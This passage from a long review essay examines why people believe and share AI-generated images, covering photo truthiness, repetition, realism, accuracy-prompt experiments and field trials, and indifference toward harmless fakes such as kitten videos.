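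In one follow-up, the researchers replaced photos with short descriptions (for John Key, a white man with short brown hair, a political leader, a podium). The descriptions worked just as well, so the effect doesn't depend on people trusting photographs. In another, a photo of macadamia nuts made students more likely to believe that macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Photos mostly increased belief in claims that were hard to judge. The researchers suggested that a photo or description helps people imagine a claim, and that people take whatever comes to mind as support for it.

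AI image generators make this kind of picture free. Someone who invents a story about a rescued donkey can generate a picture of a donkey instead of finding a photograph, and the picture can make the story more believable even if it doesn't show the rescue.

### Ease or evidence?

A competing explanation of the truthiness effect is what Zhang and colleagues call the illusion of evidence. Most photos record real events, so people are used to treating them as proof. People also assume that others show them things for a reason, so a picture beside a claim looks like an attempt to support it. On this view, viewers treat the photo as evidence and give it too much weight, rather than misreading a feeling.

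For a simple claim like "Turtles are deaf", the two explanations predict the same thing. Zhang and colleagues separated them by using comparisons. In two experiments with 1,200 Americans in total, participants judged predictions for three months ahead, such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses". Each prediction came with a photo of the first item, a photo of the second, or no photo.

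If a related photo counts as evidence, either photo should make the prediction seem truer. The fluency account predicts something else, because people process a comparison by thinking about the first item and then checking it against the second. A photo of shrimp helps them start, but a photo of roses gets in the way. The first photo should help most when the items are hard to picture without it, and the second should do most harm when they are easy to picture. This table shows how often participants answered "true":

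| Items | No photo | Photo of first item | Photo of second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to picture, experiment 1 | 53% | 62% | 50% |
| Easy to picture, experiment 1 | 54% | 54% | 46% |
| Hard to picture, experiment 2 | 51% | 58% | 52% |
| Easy to picture, experiment 2 | 52% | 54% | 47% |

The results match the fluency account closely. Photos of the second item reduced belief in comparisons between familiar things, which psychologists call a falsiness effect. The evidence account doesn't predict this. Its defenders could reply that a photo makes an item seem more important and therefore more likely to rise in price, so a photo of roses would reduce belief in a larger price rise for shrimp. Zhang and colleagues admit that this would explain the direction of the effects, but it wouldn't explain why they depend on how easy the items are to picture. This seems a good answer, though it rests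 on one kind of claim, about prices, and on differences of five to nine points.

Photos unrelated to a claim can also reduce belief in it, such as a picture of a pig beside a claim about shoelaces. This finding doesn't favour either explanation, since an irrelevant photo is both distracting and useless as evidence. The effect depends on what else people see. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* reports that when participants saw a mixture of related photos, unrelated photos and no photos, related photos raised belief and unrelated photos made no significant difference.

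People seem to notice changes in how easy content is to process more than the ease itself, so a claim with a photo stands out most beside claims without one. Nearly every Instagram post has a picture, so a photo may give a claim less of an advantage there than in a laboratory.

*The photo-truthiness effect*, King-Nyberg's (2025) thesis, tested another prediction of the fluency account in six preregistered experiments. If people mistake the ease a photo gives them for truth, they should do so more often when they can no longer see the photo, because they are less likely to discount its influence. People saw claims with or without photos and later judged the claims with no photo present. Claims that had come with photos seemed truer. Contrary to the prediction, though, the effect was no larger than when people judged the claim with the photo in front of them. The evidence account can also explain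 the lasting effect, since someone may remember having seen "proof" without remembering what it showed. Response times gave the fluency account some support, because photos seemed to sway quick answers more than slow ones. Some claims also became less believable with a photo.

A bigger problem for applying this work to social media is that the truthiness effect can vanish when other cues are present. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes four experiments that varied the picture, the credibility of the source and repetition together. Source and repetition reliably changed people's judgments, but the picture had no significant effect. The truthiness effect is probably real, but small enough for a familiar claim or a trusted account to outweigh it.

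### Repeated pictures

All the experiments described so far measured whether people believed a sentence. But viewers of low-stakes synthetic media often have only a picture, and the question is whether it shows something real.

A study led from Tel Aviv University tested whether repetition affects how credible people find images (Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues, 2026). It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data, which makes it harder to publish only favourable results. Participants saw real photographs and AI-generated images. Later they saw some of them again, mixed with new ones, and judged whether each showed a real person, place or event. They found the repeated images more credible than the new ones, whether the images were real or AI-generated. The effect held across different kinds of picture and varied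 little between individual images.

Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?* doesn't report the size of the effect of repetition, but says it was stronger among sceptical participants, who generally gave images lower ratings. Guy Grinfeld, who led the study, takes this as a sign that cautious people rely more on repetition. Another possibility is that sceptical participants' ratings had more room to rise because they started lower on the scale.

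Grinfeld calls the result a mere exposure effect, a term psychologists normally use for people coming to like things they have seen more often. Repetition probably increases liking here too. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking kept growing up to about 62 exposures, far beyond the point at which truth ratings levelled off. A familiar kitten in a feed could therefore seem both more real and more lovable, and its lovability may matter more for whether people share it.

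This study shows directly that seeing the same picture twice makes it seem more authentic. It doesn't establish that the second viewing has the largest effect, that the effect lasts a week, or that judging a picture on first sight prevents it, because those findings come from studies of sentences. It also doesn't show that fluency is the cause, and Grinfeld and colleagues leave the mechanism open. People who recognise an image may instead assume they saw it in the news.

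It is also unclear whether seeing similar pictures makes a new one feel familiar. Most people see many different AI kittens rather than the same one many times. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, repeating the gist of a statement worked at least as well as repeating its exact words (0.63 against 0.36, a difference that wasn't statistically significant), but only 16 of the 366 estimates involved rewording. If something similar holds for pictures, seeing many slightly different kittens would make the next one look more real. None of these experiments used video, the format of the trampoline rabbits.

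### Realistic pictures

Realistic pictures are often easier to recognise, but the little evidence available doesn't support the idea that this is why they seem credible. *Visualizing pathogens* reports an experiment with scientific illustrations of germs that varied in realism and in how easy their shapes were to process. People found the realistic illustrations more credible, but they also found the harder-to-process ones more credible, which is the opposite of what the fluency account predicts. Neither quality made the accompanying text more believable. The experiment was small and used drawings, so it is weak evidence about photographs of kittens, but it is a reason to treat realism and ease of processing separately.

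Viewers who are looking for fakes may even treat smoothness as a sign that a picture is fake, like the participants in Högemann and colleagues' study who found some images "too perfect". They had apparently learned that AI images are polished, just as people in laboratory experiments can learn that easy-to-process statements tend to be false.

PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated* describes a study in which 150 people rated 109 photographs of faces, then were told that some were AI-generated and judged which ones. All of the faces were real, but participants called many of them fake. They judged the faces they found attractive to be real more often, in a pattern that differed between men and women. These differences can't have come from visible errors made by an image generator. They could have come from how pleasant the faces were to look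 at, or from anything else that goes with attractiveness.

Realism does affect whether people believe a caption. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to low-stakes content. The researchers wrote a false headline for each of 20 photorealistic images from a Reddit forum for Midjourney pictures, and added 20 real photographs with true headlines. The images showed animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. The researchers deliberately left out politics and health.

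The 212 American participants first rated how realistic and how surprising each image was. Then they saw the headline and rated how strongly the image supported it. In the next phase, they saw all 40 image-headline pairs again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10. Belief in false headlines was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of support from the image. Ratings of surprise made no difference.

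So an image rated three points more realistic, but otherwise similar, was associated with about one extra point of belief. This is a correlation between ratings from the same people, and nobody tested crude and realistic versions of the same picture. Participants rated realism before they saw the headline, so a plausible headline can't have made the picture look more real. But those who suspected that a picture was AI-generated would have rated it unrealistic and doubted its headline through ordinary reasoning, not an illusion.

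In truthiness experiments, the photo is no evidence for the claim, so people swayed by it are mistaken about what it shows. Most of the pictures that matter in a feed do seem to be evidence. A genuine photograph of a whale beside a ship would show that the whale was there, so a viewer who believes the caption of a fake one is reasoning well from the false premise that the picture is real. That belief alone may be enough to make someone fall for such a post, without any effect of fluency.

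Guo and colleagues also found that people weren't especially gullible, with average belief at 4.14 for false headlines and 4.81 for true ones, both slightly below the middle of the scale. When the researchers told participants which headlines were false, belief in those headlines fell to 2.13, with a similar drop for realistic and crude images. People who knew more about the internet separated true from false headlines better, and those inclined towards conspiracy theories did worse. Scores on a test of analytical thinking made no significant difference.

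Rating the images first seems to have helped a little. Another 150 people rated their belief in the same headlines without rating the images. Their average belief in the false headlines was 4.41, compared with 4.14 among those who had rated the images. Belief in the true headlines was almost the same in both groups, so the people who had rated the images were slightly better at telling true from false, not just more suspicious. The difference was only about a quarter of a point on an 11-point scale and was narrowly significant. The second group was also recruited separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

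Still, the direction is interesting, because repetition should have raised belief among the people who rated the images. They had already seen every picture and headline once when they rated their belief, while the other group was seeing them for the first time. Examining the pictures may have cancelled the effect of familiarity, as judging the truth of product claims did for Bell and colleagues' participants. It could have worked by making people look harder at the images, or merely by making them think critically about what they were seeing. Accuracy prompts, short messages that get people to think about accuracy, rely on the second possibility.

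## Inattention, and what accuracy prompts do for text headlines

Accuracy prompts came out of a theory about why people share false news. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook, the management scientist David Rand and their colleagues have tested it in experiments since 2017. It makes four claims:

- Most people want to share only accurate news.
- They can often tell that a false headline is false when they think about it.
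- Social media keeps their attention on other things, such as how funny a post is or how many friends liked it.
- A reminder about accuracy therefore improves what they share, even though it teaches them nothing.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe people scrolling quickly, often to relax, through news mixed with content whose accuracy doesn't matter, such as family photos and cat videos. On this view, cat videos are part of the distraction, so people have little reason to think about accuracy when they see an AI-generated kitten.

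The researchers wrote the theory as a formula for how much a person wants to share a post. With only two qualities, humour and accuracy, it looks like this:

wish to share = (attention to humour × liking for humour × how funny the post is) − (attention to accuracy × dislike of sharing falsehoods × how false the post is)

In the theory, attention to each quality of a headline is either 1 or 0, and people can attend to only a few qualities at once. Suppose a woman's liking for humour is 2, her dislike of sharing falsehoods is 3, and she sees a headline that is both funny and false. If she is thinking only about humour, the headline scores 2 and she will probably share it, but if she is also thinking about accuracy, it scores −1 and she probably won't. According to the theory, a prompt makes her more likely to think about accuracy but doesn't change how much she minds sharing falsehoods. In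 one experiment, people who received a prompt did not afterwards rate accurate sharing as significantly more important than other participants did.

### Whether people care and can tell

An overwhelming majority of participants in these experiments say that it is important to share only accurate news. People can easily say this without meaning it, so their choices are better evidence. The researchers fitted the formula to those choices and estimated that the average participant disliked sharing falsehoods at least as much as she liked sharing news that suited her politics. But this estimate assumes the formula is correct. In a 2021 paper in Nature, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues attributed only about 16% of the sharing of false headlines to people who knew the headlines were false.

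There is also good evidence that people can often judge whether headlines are accurate. The average rating from a small group of ordinary people agrees with professional fact-checkers about as well as fact-checkers agree with one another. However, averaging cancels out individual mistakes, so a group can do well even when its members are mediocre judges. In some of the experiments, people rated only about 60% of true headlines as accurate.

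The evidence for distraction comes from comparing what people believe with what they say they would share. Researchers show participants the same headlines and randomly assign them either to judge whether each one is accurate or to say whether they would share it. Whether a headline is true strongly affects the accuracy judgments but has very little effect on sharing, which depends more on whether the headline suits the person's politics. The sharing group also chooses to share a larger fraction of the false headlines than the accuracy group rates as accurate, so some people are willing to share headlines they would have called false if asked.

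That gap doesn't prove inattention, because people might knowingly share a false headline to amuse their friends or cause trouble. A reminder about accuracy should have little effect on them, so researchers can use one to test the inattention theory.

### How a prompt works, and how well

In the most-tested version of an accuracy prompt, participants rate the accuracy of one headline unrelated to politics or COVID-19. Researchers sometimes present this as a pretest for another study. Participants then see a series of true and false headlines, usually on those topics, and say how likely they would be to share each one. The prompt doesn't tell them which headlines are false. Rating how funny or entertaining a headline is doesn't improve what people share afterwards, so the accuracy prompt doesn't work merely by having people rate a headline.

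Other accuracy prompts ask people how important it is to them to share only accurate news, show a 30-second video about thinking before sharing, or give brief literacy tips. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* compares several of these and finds that telling people only that others value accurate sharing was not particularly effective, perhaps because it also made them think about other people's opinions.

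Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 prompt experiments that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 American participants. The analysis includes 11 unpublished experiments, so journals' preference for positive findings can't have inflated the result. The table shows how willing people were to share headlines, from 0 to 1.

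| | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| Difference | 0.055 | 0.095 |

Accuracy prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10%, or about a sixth of a point on a six-point scale, and had no significant effect on true ones. Pennycook and Rand also describe this as a 72% increase in sharing discernment, the difference between sharing of true and false headlines. Both figures are right, but the 72% is large mainly because the difference was tiny to begin with.

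Rating a single headline cut sharing of false headlines by 8.2%, and adding further prompts to it cut sharing by 16.5%. The combinations came from different experiments, so this comparison is only a rough guide to what extra prompts add.

Accuracy prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least plausible. Across 15 experiments, the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the prompt's effect on sharing it averaged 0.77. The theory predicts this because prompted people have only their own judgment to go on, which also means that prompts do little to reduce the sharing of convincing falsehoods.

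Prompts also worked better on sets of headlines where unprompted people showed the least discernment, meaning the smallest preference for sharing true headlines over false ones. Pennycook and Rand see this as evidence for inattention, because a reminder shouldn't help much if people are confused about what is true. But some of the pattern may be a statistical artifact. The prompt's effect is the prompted group's discernment minus the control group's, so a control group that does badly by chance makes the prompt look more effective.

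Platforms could also ask people whether a post is accurate just before they share it. Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, tested this with 1,668 people. Some ticked a box to say whether each headline was accurate, and others also explained why. Both groups shared fewer false headlines and, to a lesser extent, fewer true ones, so a smaller fraction of what they shared was false.

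Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the measure. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of someone who shares 20% of the true posts she sees and 10% of the false ones. If an intervention cuts these to 15% and 5%, the difference is still ten points, so discernment as Pennycook and Rand define it hasn't changed. But if she sees equal numbers of true and false posts, the proportion of false posts among those she shares has fallen from a third to a quarter. Her followers are better off, although she shares fewer true posts.

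### Tests on real platforms

Survey participants may say what they think researchers want to hear. The 2021 Nature paper included a field experiment on Twitter that avoided this problem. The researchers found users who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing websites that publish misleading content. Bot accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" followed these users and sent those who followed back a private message asking them to judge the accuracy of a neutral headline.

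Everyone received the message on a randomly chosen date, so the researchers could compare users who had just received it with users who were still waiting. In the 24 hours after the message, users shared news from more trustworthy sources. Few replied, but reading the question may have been enough to make users think about accuracy. The experiment was too small to detect longer-lasting effects, and people who follow back a cooking bot may not be typical.

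*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports much larger trials that delivered prompts as advertisements. Researchers at Meta ran one on about 33 million American Facebook users in early 2023. For some of these users, Meta replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary ads with accuracy prompts over three weeks. Professional fact-checkers, a panel of users and Facebook's software identified posts containing misinformation.

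In the hour after the first prompt, 1.8% fewer users shared misinformation than in the control group. The effect came from the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial. Among them, the drop was 2.6%. Sharing of other posts didn't change significantly. Over the full three weeks, the researchers found no significant effect on misinformation sharing.

A separate academic team tested more frequent prompts on 75,763 active Twitter users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content. The team targeted the treatment group with about three video ads a day for at least eight days, drawn from a set of 50. This group shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% saw any of the ads, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%. The effect didn't fade during the campaign. A fourth trial, with 81,290 users who hadn't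 recently shared such content, found no significant effect.

The Twitter result is less clear than it first looks. The share of users' tweets that were low-quality didn't change significantly. In one trial, the researchers counted hashtags from a Canadian protest, which can accompany true or false statements, although counting links to low-quality websites gave similar results.

### When most posts are true

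Most survey experiments show equal numbers of true and false headlines, while real feeds contain far fewer false ones. One experiment tested whether this matters by putting 1,387 Americans in a simulated feed, where they could like or share posts or scroll past them. There were three mixes:

| Share of posts that were false | False headlines | True headlines | Ordinary social posts |
|---|---|---|---|
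| 50% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 10 | 40 | 30 |

Half of the participants first received an unusually strong prompt. It asked them to consider accuracy, told them that more than 80% of US adults think it very important to share only accurate content, and had them rate a headline about a newborn named after an emoji.

The prompt improved sharing discernment, and its effect didn't differ significantly between the mixes of true and false headlines. Without it, the odds of sharing a false headline were 1.44 times higher. Sharing of true headlines barely changed. The researchers had expected the prompt to work best when half the headlines were false, but when they tested each mix separately, that was the only one where the effect wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that seeing many false headlines may itself make people think about accuracy.

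The prompt had no significant effect on what people liked. In another experiment, with 48 social posts among 72 items, prompts slightly improved sharing discernment, but people liked false posts at least as much as without a prompt. Many people who enjoy an AI-generated kitten will like it rather than share it, so a prompt that affects only sharing would leave much of their response unchanged.

### Prompts that add information

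Evidence from outside the United States is mixed. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* describes an experiment in which more than 34,000 people each saw ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. An accuracy prompt reduced sharing of false claims by 9.4%, close to the American average.

Chan, Yi and colleagues (2025) found no such effect in *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*. They showed people in the UK, the US and Hong Kong five true and five false posts, and labelled two of the true ones "True" and two of the false ones "False". Neither prompts nor labels alone changed how accurate the posts seemed or how willing people were to share them. But people who received a prompt and then saw a false post labelled "False" believed it less and were less willing to share it.

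This combined effect fits the inattention theory, in which a prompt directs attention but adds no knowledge. The label gave people information they may not have had, and the prompt may have led them to use it. But the theory also predicts that the prompt alone would have some effect, at least for falsehoods people could recognise themselves.

A prompt can also include a hint about what to distrust. *Good news or bad news?*, a study of high-school students, tested a prompt warning that positive content is more likely to be misinformation. The warning made students considerably less willing to share false information and slightly less willing to share true information. This is relevant to low-stakes content, much of which is cheerful, but the students may have become warier of good news in general.

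### Small effects that fade

Critics have questioned how dependable and lasting these effects are. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated one of Pennycook and Rand's COVID-19 experiments and found no effect with 701 participants. After they added 882 more, a small improvement in discernment became statistically significant (p = 0.017), but that p-value doesn't correct for testing the data twice, which makes a false positive more likely. Their exploratory analysis suggested that the prompt affected only the first few headlines after it.

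*Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation* reports another series of experiments, in which an accuracy prompt did not reduce willingness to share false content. A more confrontational message reduced it by 0.2 points on a six-point scale.

Pennycook and Rand tested whether the effect of accuracy prompts faded during a session in eight of their experiments, with 10,236 participants. The improvement in discernment was somewhat larger for the first four headlines than for the rest (0.065 against 0.045), but it lasted to the end of the session. Each session contained only 20 to 30 headlines, so these experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. The Facebook trial suggests that an occasional prompt has little lasting effect, while the Twitter trials suggest that frequent, varied prompts can keep working for at least a week.

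Some people also don't take in the prompts. In the experiments with attention checks, about a third of participants failed most of the checks, and prompts had no detectable effect on this group. People who click through a survey without reading it may behave like people who scroll past an ad. But the checks came after the prompt, so comparisons between attentive and inattentive people are less reliable.

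Lin and Pennycook argue that small effects can still be useful. When one person doesn't share a post, her followers are less likely to see it and share it in turn, and the reductions are similar in size to what digital advertising usually achieves. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), lead researcher Hause Lin says that prompts designed to reach more people for longer could do much better. Nobody has shown this on a platform yet, and Glauser reports that researchers think social media companies have become less interested in such tools.

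### Republicans and Democrats

Prompts would be much less useful if they failed on the people who share the most false news. US Republicans shared more of it in several of these studies, and in 2022 a group led by the psychologist Sander van der Linden wrote that prompts had "little to no effect" on them. The two sides then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing views agree on a method and analyse the same data together.

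*On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 ways. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing*, gives the reductions in false sharing as 3.3% to 14.6% for Republicans and 7.6% to 19.1% for Democrats.

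Half of the analyses suggested that prompts were slightly less effective for Republicans, and the researchers never agreed on whether that difference is real. Rating a single headline worked significantly less well for Republicans. In Pennycook and Rand's earlier analysis, the gap between parties appeared among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but not in more representative samples. The Twitter ad trials found no significant difference between parties. So prompts seem to work on Republicans, though they may work less well.

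### Sharing by habit

A rival theory holds that many people share false news out of habit. In a 2023 paper, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood reported that the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 39% of the false headlines shared. Under both theories, people share without stopping to consider accuracy. The inattention theory predicts that a reminder to consider accuracy will help, but Ceylan and her colleagues concluded that reminders don't deter habitual sharers.

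In one experiment, 839 people saw 16 headlines. Half judged the accuracy of all 16 before saying which they would share, and the others did the tasks in the opposite order. To measure habit, participants also rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do automatically". Judging accuracy first improved discernment on average, and there was no significant evidence that the improvement depended on habit.

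Clearer Thinking, which re-evaluates published psychology studies, points out in *Report #12* (2025) that this result doesn't support the conclusion. The researchers would also have found no difference between habitual and other sharers if judging accuracy had helped every participant equally.

The re-evaluation also found that the study had no checks for careless or automated responses, and that one of the four habit questions mistakenly asked about reading news instead of sharing it. It also found that the published comparisons featured "weak" habitual sharers, whom the researchers defined as scoring 0.87 or less, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

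The method of calculating discernment may also have exaggerated the difference between habitual and other sharers. In one of Clearer Thinking's simulations, strong habitual sharers share five of eight true headlines and four of eight false ones, while weak ones share two true headlines and one false one. Sharers in both groups make nine good decisions out of 16, but the paper's method rates the weak sharers as more discerning. A third of what the weak sharers post is false, compared with four ninths for the strong sharers, so the rating has some merit as a description of what their followers see, though not of how well they choose what to share.

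Ceylan and colleagues replied that they had replicated the findings many times and that corrected versions of the analysis gave almost identical results. Clearer Thinking didn't run a new experiment and accepts that the findings could be true.

The ad trials are better evidence on whether reminders reach habitual sharers. In those trials, prompts worked only on people who had recently shared misinformation, a group that presumably includes many habitual sharers. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, propose changing the feedback platforms give users, so that posts earn signs of trust as well as likes. That could help even if reminders also work, because it would reward accuracy every time someone posts.

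### What a prompt presupposes

In the formula, a prompt can only change a person's attention to accuracy. The formula multiplies that attention by how much she minds sharing falsehoods and by how false the post is (in practice, how false it seems to her). If either of these is zero, the prompt makes no difference.

Pennycook and Rand accept that accuracy prompts work only if people can recognise, to some extent, that content is false, and they recommend measuring how believable the content is before testing a prompt on it. This requirement is a serious obstacle to using prompts on photorealistic images. If people do no better than guessing even when asked directly, as in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, a reminder to think about accuracy won't help them. Prompts could still help with obvious fakes such as the trampoline rabbits.

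People would also have to care whether what they share is accurate. The evidence that they do comes almost entirely from questions about news, mostly political news and COVID-19, although *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a test with entertainment headlines. Someone can sincerely say it is important to share only accurate news and still see no reason to apply that to a picture of a kitten.

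## Indifference, and why accuracy prompts may fail on harmless fakes

Indifference means not minding whether content is real. Two women might each send their mother an AI-generated video of a kitten. The first would rather not share a fake but didn't think about whether the video was real, so she is inattentive. The second is indifferent, because she just wants to make her mother smile and would send the video even if she knew it was fake. A reminder about accuracy may stop the first woman but should make no difference to the second.

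The reverse inference is less safe. Someone who ignores a reminder may be indifferent, but she may also be unable to tell that the video is fake, or may mind a little without minding enough to find out. Telling her outright that the video is AI-generated separates these cases better, because it saves her the work of finding out. Each kind of viewer should react as follows:

| Viewer | After a reminder about accuracy | After learning that the video is AI-generated |
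|---|---|---|
| Cares and can tell, but isn't thinking about it | Shares less | Shares less |
| Cares, but can't tell | No change | Shares less |
| Cares a little, but not enough to check | Little or no change | Shares a little less |
| Doesn't care | No change | No change |

Tests of accuracy prompts on harmless content have used only reminders. When sharing doesn't change in these tests, the cause could be indifference, inability or mild concern.

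### When checking isn't worth the trouble

A viewer who minds only a little may have good reason not to check. One simple rule is to check only when

chance that the content is fake × cost of falling for it > cost of checking

This example uses invented figures. Ana sees a kitten video and thinks there is an even chance that it is fake. She would pay 2 cents to avoid feeling slightly silly if a friend later pointed out that it was. Checking would take half a minute, which she values at 10 cents. The expected benefit of checking is 0.5 × 2 = 1 cent, so she scrolls on. An accuracy prompt might convince her that the video is almost certainly fake, but even at 100% the benefit would be only 2 cents, still less than her time is worth.

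Next, Ana sees a picture of some hot springs and considers driving there. She thinks there is only a 2% chance that they don't exist, but a wasted trip would cost her $200. The left side is now $4, or 40 times the cost of checking. So it can make sense for her to check the springs but not the kitten, even though she trusts the picture of the springs more.

According to truth-default theory, which comes from research on lying, people treat what they see as true until something makes them suspicious, so most viewers never estimate the chance that an image is fake. *BAI (Believable AI Imagery)* (2026), a concept paper, applies this idea to AI images of ordinary things such as meeting rooms, shop shelves and receipts. Advice to zoom in or check the source helps only people who are already suspicious, and nothing in a picture of a parking lot makes people suspicious.

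Checking can also be slow and unreliable. In a small trial described in the paper, the author made more than 100 such images and asked Google's Gemini whether each of 39 of them was AI-generated. Gemini classified 17 as AI-generated, 12 as likely AI-generated, and ten as likely real photographs. It sometimes gave different answers about the same image, and a usage limit allowed only about ten checks a day. The author had picked images that looked ordinary, so these numbers don't measure how well Gemini detects AI images in general. But a check that misses some fakes is less useful, which gives people another reason not to check.

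The rule counts only Ana's own costs, so it can be reasonable for her but bad for everyone else. Suppose each fake that she shares unchecked costs other people 50 cents in total, through wasted time, misplaced donations or enquiries to wildlife groups. Including those costs raises the left side to 0.5 × 52 = 26 cents, which is more than the 10 cents that checking costs. If 100,000 people in Ana's position share such videos without checking, other people lose about $25,000, while all the checks would have cost $10,000.

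The harm from an unchecked picture can fall on other people, which economists call an externality. The publican in Weldborough spent months answering questions about nonexistent hot springs because other people hadn't checked the pictures. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that mistakes about AI videos of everyday scenes have few immediate consequences, but that people who share the videos as real may pass on a distorted view of the world.

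Asking everyone to check everything would also be wasteful, since one good check could serve all of a video's viewers if they could see the result. Organisations that receive many images, such as tax offices handling photographs of receipts, could check a random sample and compare the images with other records, according to the concept paper.

### A dog, a baby and a false headline

The closest test of accuracy prompts on low-stakes synthetic media is a small preregistered experiment in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (Rojas-Constain, 2024). The participants were 525 Colombians with an average age of 32. A random half first judged whether a neutral news headline was truthful.

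All participants then saw four items in random order: an AI-generated video of a dog carrying a baby as a person would, a real video of a dog with a baby, and a false and a real headline about the viral disease mpox. For each item, they said whether they would share it privately and whether they would share it publicly. They also wrote a comment of at least 20 characters and said whether they had seen the item before.

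The prompt reduced sharing of the false headline and had no significant effect on the other items. The table gives the p-values, the probabilities of seeing a difference at least this large if the prompt had no effect.

| Item | Sharing after the prompt | p, private | p, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| False mpox headline | Fell | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| Real mpox headline | No clear change | 0.661 | 0.682 |
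| AI video of dog and baby | Rose slightly, if at all | 0.429 | 0.300 |
| Real video of dog and baby | Rose slightly, if at all | 0.160 | 0.053 |

Rojas-Constain doesn't report a test of whether the prompt's effects on the false headline and the AI video differ, and a significant effect on only one of them doesn't show that they do. If the experiment measured both effects about equally precisely, the published p-values imply a p-value of roughly 0.03 for the difference, for both private and public sharing. So the prompt probably did affect the two items differently. Most of the difference comes from the drop in sharing of the headline, and the rest from the slight rise in sharing of the video.

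The result is weaker evidence about whether prompts have a small effect on such videos. If about a third of people would share an item without a prompt, an experiment with two groups of 262 can reliably detect only a change of about 11 percentage points. In Pennycook and Rand's pooled experiments, prompts reduced sharing of false headlines by about 3 points. The experiment would very likely have missed an effect of that size on the dog video. It also probably overestimated the effect on the mpox headline, since only an unusually large drop could have reached significance.

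The experiment also used only one item of each type. Prompts work best on headlines that already seem implausible, so the result may depend on how believable this headline and this video were. Rojas-Constain planned to infer from the comments whether participants had believed the video. Writing a comment on every item may have made the unprompted group think harder than people do when scrolling a feed, which would hide some of the prompt's effect.

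Even if the difference is real, it has at least two explanations, as Rojas-Constain acknowledges, because the headline was text about a health emergency and the other item was a cute video. People may have ignored the prompt because the video looked convincing (inability) or because they didn't think it mattered whether a funny video was real (indifference). A simpler explanation could be that asking whether a headline is truthful makes people think about headlines but not about dog videos.

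Participants were about twice as willing to share almost everything privately as publicly. If harmless fakes spread mostly through family chats, field trials that count public posts on Twitter will miss much of that sharing.

### Entertaining headlines

Testing prompts on harmless text removes the difference in format. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in one of the 19 studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which compared people with "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person using that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers showed 1,003 people 16 amusing headlines and asked how likely they were to share each one, from 1 to 6. Eight were true, including one about the theft of a solid gold toilet, and eight were false, including one about glow-in-the-dark bees in the Amazon.

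One group received no prompt, a second rated how funny a headline was, a third rated the accuracy of two headlines, and a fourth said whether it is important to share only accurate and unbiased content.

Without a prompt, people were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones (2.82 against 2.79). The two accuracy prompts, rating two headlines and answering a question about importance, shifted the difference towards true headlines by 0.05 and 0.03 points, both far from significant. The digital twins gained 0.61 and 0.44 points, as the inattention theory predicts. Peng and colleagues suggest that the models, unlike people, don't enjoy entertaining content, so nothing competes with accuracy.

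The human result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The average gain Pennycook and Rand found would be about 0.2 points on this scale. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of rating two headlines runs from −0.16 to 0.25, so it includes both that gain and no effect. The study's more detailed analysis of individual headlines gives a narrower interval, from −0.09 to 0.19, which just excludes that gain.

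People weren't completely indifferent to the prompts. Those who answered the question about importance became less willing to share both false and true headlines, by about 0.3 points each. They seem to have become more cautious about everything, perhaps because the true headlines were as odd as the false ones. Spotify really did make playlists for dogs, for example, but someone who doesn't know that can respond to a request for accuracy only by sharing less.

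But participants could have used the sources to choose what to share. Each false headline came with a source such as The National Enquirer or Quora, and each true one with a source such as the BBC or The Economist. At the end of the study, participants rated the sources of the false headlines 28% trustworthy on average and those of the true ones 72%. That they apparently didn't use the sources looks more like indifference than inability, although people may distrust a source in general without thinking that a particular story is false.

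So low stakes may be enough to weaken a prompt even without a convincing picture. The evidence for each combination of stakes and format is as follows:

| | News about health or politics | Harmless or amusing content |
|---|---|---|
| Text headlines | Prompts cut sharing of false headlines by about 10% (Pennycook and Rand) | No clear gain in discernment across 16 headlines (Peng and colleagues) |
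| Photorealistic images or video | Apparently untested | No clear fall in sharing of one AI video (Rojas-Constain) |

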